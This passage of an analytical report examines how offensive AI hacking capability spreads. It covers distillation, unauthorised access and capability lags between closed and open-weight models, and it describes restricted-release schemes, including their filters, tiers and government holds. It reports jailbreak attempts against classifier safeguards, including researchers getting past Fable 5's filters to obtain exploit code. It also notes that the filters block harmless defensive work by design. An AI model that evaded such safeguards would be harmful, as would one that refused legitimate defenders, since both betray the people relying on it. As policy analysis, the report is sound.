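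Distillation requires many answers from the stronger model, a reasonably good model to train, and enough chips to do the training. Anthropic tries to slow it by detecting coordinated accounts, checking customers' identities, sharing warning signs with other developers, and working on ways to make outputs less useful for training. Restricting a model to vetted users should slow distillation much more, since a rival can't collect millions of answers from a model it can't query. That protection ends, or at least weakens, when the developer sells the model to the general public.

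### Stolen weights and unauthorised access

Someone who stole a closed model's weights would be in the same position as someone who downloaded an open-weight model. The thief would need a way past the developer's security or help from an insider, and would also need the hardware to run a very large model.

OpenAI treats theft, leaks and insiders as serious risks in its action plan. Its defences include isolating sensitive systems, limiting staff to the access they need, monitoring for unusual activity, and considering risks from its hardware and software suppliers. The plan does not report that anyone has stolen a model, so concern about this route is based on what could happen, whereas there are reported cases of distillation and unauthorised access.

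In the best-known case of unauthorised access, a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on one unnamed source and on documents its reporters had seen. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group was still using the model two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic told the trade publication PYMNTS that it was investigating and had found no evidence of activity beyond its outside vendors' systems (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*).

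These people apparently only wanted to try the model. But a restricted release is only as secure as the least careful organisation with access, and more organisations get access as the developer helps more defenders. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners on top of roughly 50, each of which had to meet security requirements first.

Some buyers also get access to models through resellers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it found commercial services reselling it there, including one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Buying access this way takes much less skill than stealing weights, but it also gives the buyer much less, because the model's safeguards still apply and the developer can cut the buyer off once it notices. Identity checks, monitoring and quick closure of accounts slow this resale, though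 resellers replace closed accounts with new ones.

### Published techniques and tools

Because results depend so much on the system around a model, capability can spread through good systems without a new model. Fort published an outline of how the search was organised, as did Carlini and colleagues for theirs. Such publications help defenders and may also help anyone else with a capable model.

Anthropic has been more careful with the tools it built for Glasswing's partners, which it shares on request with security teams it trusts. This slows copying, but others can build similar tools cheaply, as Fort did. Published techniques help people less if they lack a capable model, and there is no sign yet that a scanner enables a weak model to write good exploits.

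### The cryptography weaknesses of December 2026

A discovery, like a model, can spread when a second developer makes the same discovery independently. Anthropic and OpenAI gave an example in December 2026 involving cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data private online and let a computer check who it is communicating with. A weakness in one of these methods is present in every program that uses it, however carefully the programmers worked.

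Anthropic had already published some findings of this kind. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. The attacks did not affect any system in use. At the end of November, Anthropic published theoretical work on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the newest standards, after showing the results to outside cryptographers and the US government.

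Unlike the earlier findings, the discoveries that three US agencies disclosed on 2 December affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". AI companies had told the agencies about them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The next day a British official confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that his agency had learned of it through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

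On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to publish. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies moved up the replacement of their own cryptography, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

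Withholding details made more sense here than it would for an ordinary flaw. Larkspur's volunteers can write a patch in days, but no single maker can fix a weakness in the mathematics. Organisations everywhere have to replace the method, which takes years, so withholding details for only ninety days would achieve very little. An executive order signed in June gave US agencies until 2035 to finish the replacement, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems.

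But the companies could not warn people without also giving rivals a clue. Telling everyone to adopt post-quantum standards suggests that the trouble lies in the older cryptography those standards replace. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, publicly told people to worry about anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older cryptography (remarks collected in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). A capable rival now knows there is something to find and roughly where to look, although it still lacks the method.

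Secrecy also made it harder for defenders to decide what to do. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government had disclosed whether the findings weaken the affected methods or break them completely. Without that information, rumours spread, including fears that banks and much of the internet would be exposed within days or weeks.

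According to the statement, the two companies made their discoveries separately, so secrecy at one would not have prevented the other's discovery. However, the statement does not make clear whether they found the same weaknesses, and outsiders cannot tell how far apart the discoveries were without the dates. Both companies also used unreleased models that are among the strongest in the world. That two leading developers reached this capability at about the same time is good evidence that neither can count on being the only one to have it, but weak evidence that a criminal group with an open-weight model could follow soon.

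The companies used the likelihood of further discoveries to argue against limits on their own research, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs". They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. She may well be right, but replacing cryptography is slow, and a discovery made a year later would give everyone a valuable extra year to do it.

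### What could slow the spread

Computing power is the most obvious limit. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Very few organisations can spend that much. Chinese developers also face American restrictions on chip sales, and Stewart cites research that finds China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. Some chips still get through, and he cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia.

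This is a good reason to expect the leaders to stay ahead, but a much weaker reason to expect that nobody else will reach the level of Mythos Preview, because that level is fixed while costs fall. Z.ai more than doubled its score on both exploitation tests without training a new base model. Chip limits would still help, because an attacker also needs computing power to run a model, and searching for flaws takes many runs.

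Unpublished training methods are harder to assess. The gap between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 suggests that training choices matter a great deal, so a developer who keeps good methods secret may hold a lead for a while. But outsiders can often guess the general approach. Millidge proposed one for Mythos Preview within days, and Z.ai greatly improved its own model with practice on cyber tasks. A rival may still need many expensive experiments to work out the details.

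Developers can also withhold a model. Anthropic did so in April, and OpenAI initially limited Astra's strongest cyber functions to trusted testers. Withholding a model hinders distillation and resale, but neither company meant the restriction to be permanent. In June, Anthropic wrote that it was working as quickly as it could towards safely offering Mythos-level capabilities to everyone, but had not yet developed strong enough safeguards.

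Restraint by the American companies would also not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a comparable model. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models. Such rules could restrict what companies in the United States publish or host, but they would have much less effect on a Chinese developer or on copies that people had already downloaded.

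## How quickly other developers have caught up

A developer that holds back a model gives defenders only as much time as its rivals need to build something similar. Researchers measure this as capability lag, the time between the release of a leading closed model and the release of another model that performs as well on the same tests. The lag is hard to measure because a newer model may match different closed models on different tests.

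### One model with two different lags

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models in two ways.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as exploiting a flaw, attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest eight require more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of February 2026. The lag was therefore four months, from February to June.

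The second test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had got about as far, so the lag on this test was just under seven months.

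AISI trusts the four-month figure more because it has many narrow tasks but only a few ranges. AISI also can't tell why GLM-5.2 stalled. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for one step, or been unable to keep a long plan going.

AISI's summary gives a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. That range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. Its model was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for hacking even when it was new.

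For most of 2025 the lag was longer. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September lagged by six to ten months. Results from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are consistent with this. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 50.5 on a test of attacking web applications, compared with 66.7 for Anthropic's Opus 4, which was then almost six months old.

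### GPT-5.5 and the other closed models

OpenAI caught up much faster than any open-weight developer, mainly because it was already close. On the day of the Mythos Preview announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model. By the end of April, AISI had tested GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, and the model completed the whole attack in two of ten runs. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, had done so in three of ten. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

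The lag on those tests was less than a month, but the comparison made GPT-5.5 look closer to Mythos Preview than it was. Ten runs are too few to distinguish a model that succeeds twice from one that succeeds three times, and AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI tested the stronger version that Glasswing's partners had. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that range before.

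CAISI later tested both companies' models with their outer safeguards switched off and published the scores in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On a set of difficult capture-the-flag problems, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 and Mythos Preview 65.6. On ExploitBench, which tests building browser exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. OpenAI had therefore matched Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag problems within weeks, but was still well behind at building exploits, the kind of task that worried Anthropic most. It had closed that gap by August, when GPT-5.6 Sol produced more complete exploits than Anthropic's model on ExploitGym in Z.ai's comparison.

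By late July, four other closed models that were already publicly available had also completed the range The Last Ones. The best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

None of this gave attackers direct access to the capability. OpenAI kept strict safeguards on its public models and gave less restricted versions only to defenders it had vetted. A second closed model gives attackers another company to deceive or break into, but they would not need to do either to use an open-weight model of the same strength.

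### Open-weight models from June to October

CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 with different tests from AISI's and also matched it to Opus 4.6. It combined several benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, based on which models solve which tasks. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance of solving a task would succeed about 91% of the time with 400 more points.

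By the same method, GLM-5.2's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind in general ability but only four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI's figures instead show a longer lag in hacking than in general ability. Open-weight models have been an average of four months behind on its general index since January 2026, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

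Part of this disagreement probably comes from how the two organisations measure the lag. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). Stewart counts back from late October, when Epoch AI was writing, and gets six to seven months. AISI counts back from the open model's release. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so AISI's method would give a lag of four or five months from the same scores.

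Both ways of counting are useful. AISI's measures how long a rival took to catch up. Epoch AI's measures the age of the best capability that anyone can download today, which grows every day until somebody publishes a better model. Stewart also warns that some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the British and American institutes tested it together before the company published the weights. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but far behind the best American models at 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. Just over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, an open-weight developer had produced one that could sometimes do so.

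Kimi K3 was further behind at exploits. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. ExploitBench awards partial credit, but Kimi K3 gained full control of the target on none of the 41 flaws, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for this uneven profile. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced offensive requests, so a rival that trains its model on Claude's answers would collect very few examples of exploit building. Its model might match Claude on ordinary tests and still lack this skill. This explanation fits the scores, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot of copying Claude in this way, but nobody outside Moonshot knows what Kimi K3 was trained on.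 If the explanation is right, developers have a good reason to keep blocking such requests, but the protection would not last long because a rival can give its model its own practice at exploit building, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.3.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

On 23 October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised its weights by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so, as with GLM-5.3, the developer did not need a new base model. Moonshot also said it had reduced the model's hacking skills by cutting hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

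AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well as Mythos at attacking three new simulated networks, which had stronger security than the older ones. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, is one of the most restricted American models, but its safeguards were switched off for the comparison.

The first range was a small company network called Doing Life. Every machine ran live antivirus software, and the designers had disabled the weaker ways of logging in. Each model started inside the network and had 23 steps to complete. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed all of them in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On average, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 and Mythos 5 reached step 19.

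A harder version of the same network was fully patched and gave ordinary accounts fewer permissions. The model started outside the network without a password and could get in only through a website that the designers had deliberately left vulnerable. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never succeeded, though its best attempt reached step 21 (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). Neither model completed Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's ranges, although two newer OpenAI models had.

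"Comparable" here means that AISI found no clear difference between the models, which is weaker than showing that they are equal. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Ten attempts could easily fail to reveal that one model is twice as reliable as the other.

Whichever model is slightly better, the main finding is that an open-weight model can now attack a small network with ordinary protections from beginning to end, at least some of the time. It also refused none of AISI's tasks. GLM-5.2 had been only a little more cautious. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an exploit when asked to do so as a technical task.

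Moonshot's cut to the hacking data evidently did not remove this ability. The cut may have had some effect, but nobody can tell how much without scores for a version trained without it. An intrusion also depends heavily on planning, using ordinary tools and recovering from mistakes, and a developer can't easily remove those skills from a model it sells for long programming tasks.

### What an attack run costs

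Open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. AISI estimated the following costs for one full run of 100 million tokens on a range, based on the developers' advertised prices.

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

AISI also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so that failed runs would not make a model look cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. These figures use list prices, which a company may set low to win customers, and AISI ran the open models through other providers.

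In the December tests, each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, but an attacker also has to pay for failed attempts. If those cost about the same, the total per success is about $140 on Doing Life, where the model succeeded in three in ten attempts, and about $420 on the harder version, where it succeeded in one in ten. Both amounts are far less than a human expert's time would cost. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.

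Building an exploit costs more than breaking in through a known weakness. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had GLM-5.3 work from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached Firefox's users. The model built working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost about twice as much in the spring, but the targets were too different for a proper comparison.

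These prices apply when someone else runs the model. An attacker who wants to avoid being watched has to run it privately. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. That is almost four times as many as GLM-5.3, which already needed a powerful server.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In June, two months after Logan Graham's forecast of six to 18 months, Anthropic wrote that it expected "many other AI companies" to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, and that those companies could release the models without safeguards against misuse. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since made its own forecast, which AISI cited in December.

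| Forecast | Period it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Graham, April 2026: others release similar models in 6 to 18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 | GPT-5.5 came close on The Last Ones in under a month but took second place on exploits. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on new ranges after six and a half months. |
| Anthropic, June 2026: many other companies have such models in 6 to 12 months | December 2026 to June 2027 | OpenAI has one, and Moonshot has one by the standard of the ranges. Z.ai is part of the way there on exploits. |
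| National Cyber Security Centre: the best closed capabilities of late 2026 reach open-weight models | 2027 | Not yet due. |

OpenAI caught up sooner than Graham forecast. His forecast was about right for open-weight models, though slightly cautious, since the first match on the ranges came near the beginning of his period. It covered any AI company, so GPT-5.5 counts against it, though less than the first reports suggested. The June forecast was for "many" companies, and only two or three count so far, but it has until June 2027 to come true.

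AISI's July figures would have given a better forecast than either, although AISI did not offer them as one. Adding four to seven months to 7 April gives a period from early August to early November. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, and its weights were due by 4 November.

This success could have been luck. The essay *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes backward-looking from forward-looking gaps. DeepSeek's R1 passed a threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview first had, but it isn't obvious whether that figure describes the gap when o1-preview came out or when R1 did. Defenders want the forward-looking figure, the time until someone matches today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it has happened. In July, AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. One open-weight model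 has since done so on the ranges.

### What the lag leaves out

AISI said in December that the gap between open-weight and closed models had "broadly held", which means that open-weight models were improving about as fast as closed ones. Lyptus Research measured hacking skill by the length of the tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Its summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, reports that this length has been doubling every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, and that the open-weight GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. If both figures stayed the same, open-weight models would always be limited to tasks half as long as the leading models could handle, but within a year those tasks would be more than four times as long as before. A hospital has to defend itself against whatever the attacking model can do,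 however far that model is behind the leader.

The choice of starting point also affects the result. AISI matched Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, which gives a lag of about four and a half months. However, Epoch AI notes that Mythos 5 was only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, which came out two months earlier. If Mythos Preview could have done as well on the new ranges, the true lag was about six and a half months. A statistical bias, which *How far behind are open models?* calls a winner's curse, has the opposite effect and makes open-weight models look further behind than they are. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run, and closed models get more chances at one because more of them usually take each test.

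Measuring lags from release dates can be misleading. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally, and sharing it with a very small group, before the April announcement. Every lag behind Anthropic would be longer if counted from the day the company first had the capability. If American developers waited longer to release their best models, the measured lag would shrink even though their rivals had become no faster.

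AISI thinks its July tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. An attacker would make that effort, and the gains can be large. When Lyptus Research reran GPT-5.3-Codex with a budget of ten million tokens on the tasks it had failed, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about three hours to more than ten. People who have a model's weights can also retrain it for months after its release, so its score in the first week tends to understate what it can eventually do.

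The comparisons also favour closed models, because AISI and CAISI switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure what they could do. Ordinary customers can't do that, so the best hacking tool available to a criminal without special access may already be an open-weight model, even if closed models are more capable without their safeguards.

All of these ranges are easier than a real network in some important ways. Nobody monitors them, and a model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm, whereas a real company may have staff who notice an intruder at step 5 and disconnect the machine. The Last Ones and both versions of Doing Life also contain an attack path built in by their designers, so there is always one to find. The ranges can show that a model is able to carry out a long attack on a poorly monitored network, which many small organisations have, but they are much weaker evidence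 that it could do the same to a bank.

A developer's lag on one task is also a poor guide to its lag on another. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. But GPT-6 Astra was one of the two models that completed the range where Kimi K3.1 Pro failed. AISI's December study did not test exploit building, which was Kimi K3's weakest skill in July and is where the effect of Moonshot's removal of hacking data would be most likely to show.

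## Forms of restricted and staggered release

Between April and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and the US government each withheld a powerful model from some of the people who wanted it. These decisions differed in who made them, who got access, and whether anyone could withdraw the model afterwards, though press reports often group them together. The practice predates the current concern about AI hacking. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over about nine months because it feared people would misuse the full version.

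In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, described three approaches to access. A developer can promote access to a capability by getting it to as many defenders as possible. It can manage access by giving users different amounts depending on who they are and what they need. Or it can deny access by default, with a few exceptions. The institute proposed stricter policies for more dangerous capabilities, but under every policy it wanted defenders to get access first, so that they could prepare before attackers had something similar.

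A developer can apply these policies to individual capabilities rather than whole models. One model might explain a published flaw to anyone, write an exploit for it only for a security team the developer has vetted, and attack a live network only for a few specialists. Most 2026 arrangements mix the policies this way.

### A small chosen group

Project Glasswing began by denying access to all but about 50 partners. Anthropic chooses the partners, and for the June expansion it consulted the US government, the security industry and existing partners. It looked for organisations where a successful attack would do the most damage. For most of the roughly 150 new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors the first group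 had not covered well.

Larkspur's two volunteers would probably not have qualified, since a few hundred hospitals treat far fewer than 100 million people. But Anthropic promised to prioritize maintainers of critical open-source software in later rounds.

Partners could use Mythos Preview directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, with Anthropic's usage credits to cover the partners' work. From 9 June, partners could switch to Mythos 5, which was priced at $10 and $50 respectively and which Anthropic described as comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases.

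From that date Anthropic also kept all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that passed through another company's cloud. It promised to use the records only for safety and to log every time an employee looked at them. The records help Anthropic notice misuse, and it can then close the account, but it can't take back flaws and exploits that a partner has already obtained. Limiting release to a few partners also doesn't guarantee that only they will use the model, since outsiders got into Mythos Preview on its first day.

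Glasswing has no end date. Anthropic expects "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and Glasswing's 200 partners are at most about one in a thousand of that number. Anthropic therefore plans a trusted access programme that cybersecurity organisations can apply to join, which would make Glasswing much more like OpenAI's scheme.

### Tiers by verified identity

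OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which opened in February 2026, is a form of managed access. People and organisations apply, OpenAI checks their identity and intended use, and its models refuse fewer requests from those it approves. In April, soon after the Mythos Preview announcement, OpenAI added tiers and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model with fewer restrictions on security work. At first, only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers could use it, so the programme started out narrower than planned.

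OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses an already public flaw to illustrate the levels of access that existed in May. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working demonstration of the flaw and offered a harmless check instead. For a user with Trusted Access, the same model wrote the demonstration but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber would do both. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Even for users with Trusted Access, the filters on GPT-5.5 still blocked activities such as stealing passwords and planting malware.

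In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced security testing. Approval for Blue made almost no difference to requests involving advanced attack techniques. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users could get, completed 95.0%.

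OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at finding zero-days and building exploits, so the top tier now offered some extra skill along with fewer refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym but did worse than Sol on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns.

By late November, OpenAI had further restricted access to its newest models. Blue users could get reduced refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two GPT-6 models, but only Red users could get them on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Individuals could not apply for Red. GPT-6 Cyber required separate approval on top of Red, and organisations could call it from their own software only from approved network addresses. A security consultant working alone could therefore get reduced refusals on a good model, but generally not on the best one.

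Anyone who takes over an account after its owner passes an identity check also gets the owner's access. OpenAI responded by requiring hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts from 1 September. It also forbids customers from reselling access or building it into products for outsiders, monitors use, and can withdraw approval. The tiers have no planned end, but OpenAI retires individual models and will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027.

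### General release with filters

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and called its new safeguards "robust enough for a general release". A week earlier, it had written that it still lacked the safeguards to offer Mythos-level capabilities to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from a handful of users to a public version in less than three months.

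Anthropic's position changed less than it might seem. On 2 June it was looking for safeguards that were strong and precise, and it described those on Fable 5 as stricter than it would like. The public got most of the model's general ability but almost none of its hacking ability.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. On Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When they detect one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

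The classifiers block a lot of harmless work by design, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. A person who gets slightly past the filter reaches requests that were probably harmless, and has to get much further to reach the dangerous ones.

In Anthropic's own tests, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but those tests did not include attempts to evade the filters. In a separate test of evasion, participants in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests. AISI had less time and made some progress towards one. Anthropic thinks nobody can rule out such techniques completely, and aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. It keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days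 to help with detection.

This form of release has no end date either. Anthropic can tighten or loosen the filters at any time, and plans to narrow them as they distinguish attack from defence more accurately. Until then, some defenders without special access will be refused help, as Hugging Face was when it tried to use American models to investigate its breach.

### A delay before publishing weights

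On 14 August, Z.ai began a planned two-week hold on GLM-5.3's weights, with access for selected security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days early according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

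The delay lasted eleven days. That was enough time for Z.ai to finish some tests and for its partners to try the model, but hardly enough for the partners to find many flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes.

Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It also planned to offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. Only the training is included in the downloaded model, and Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

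*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. "Permanent" is slightly too strong, since a company can drop its own rules at any time. But unlike Anthropic, which could reverse the release of Fable 5 if the filters failed, Z.ai had no way to reverse the release of GLM-5.3. A developer that publishes weights has to do all its testing beforehand, and eleven days seems short for that.

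### Government holds

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for releasing models with advanced hacking skills. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the NSA director decide which models count, with the help of classified tests. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

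The order does not specify how long the partners should have the model before the public does, and it states that it creates no mandatory licensing requirement. It also promotes access by directing federal cyber defenders to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including these models where appropriate.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export control law to require a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The requirement, set out in a letter, also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, three days after they became available.

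The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, one of Glasswing's launch partners, had got past Fable 5's filters. The model had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

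If that is right, the order kept nothing from attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The government also reasonably worried that a technique that worked on easy flaws might work on harder ones. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, and that the government's own researchers at CAISI considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

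The Commerce Department ended the hold in steps. On 26 June it allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, and the public could use the model from 1 July, 19 days after losing access. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted routine programming more often. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

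The order's legal basis was shaky. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the government's approach novel. Under three earlier official opinions, using software remotely is not an export, and a bill before Congress would have given the Commerce Department the power it now assumed it had. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Outsiders could not easily judge the government's case because the government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted.

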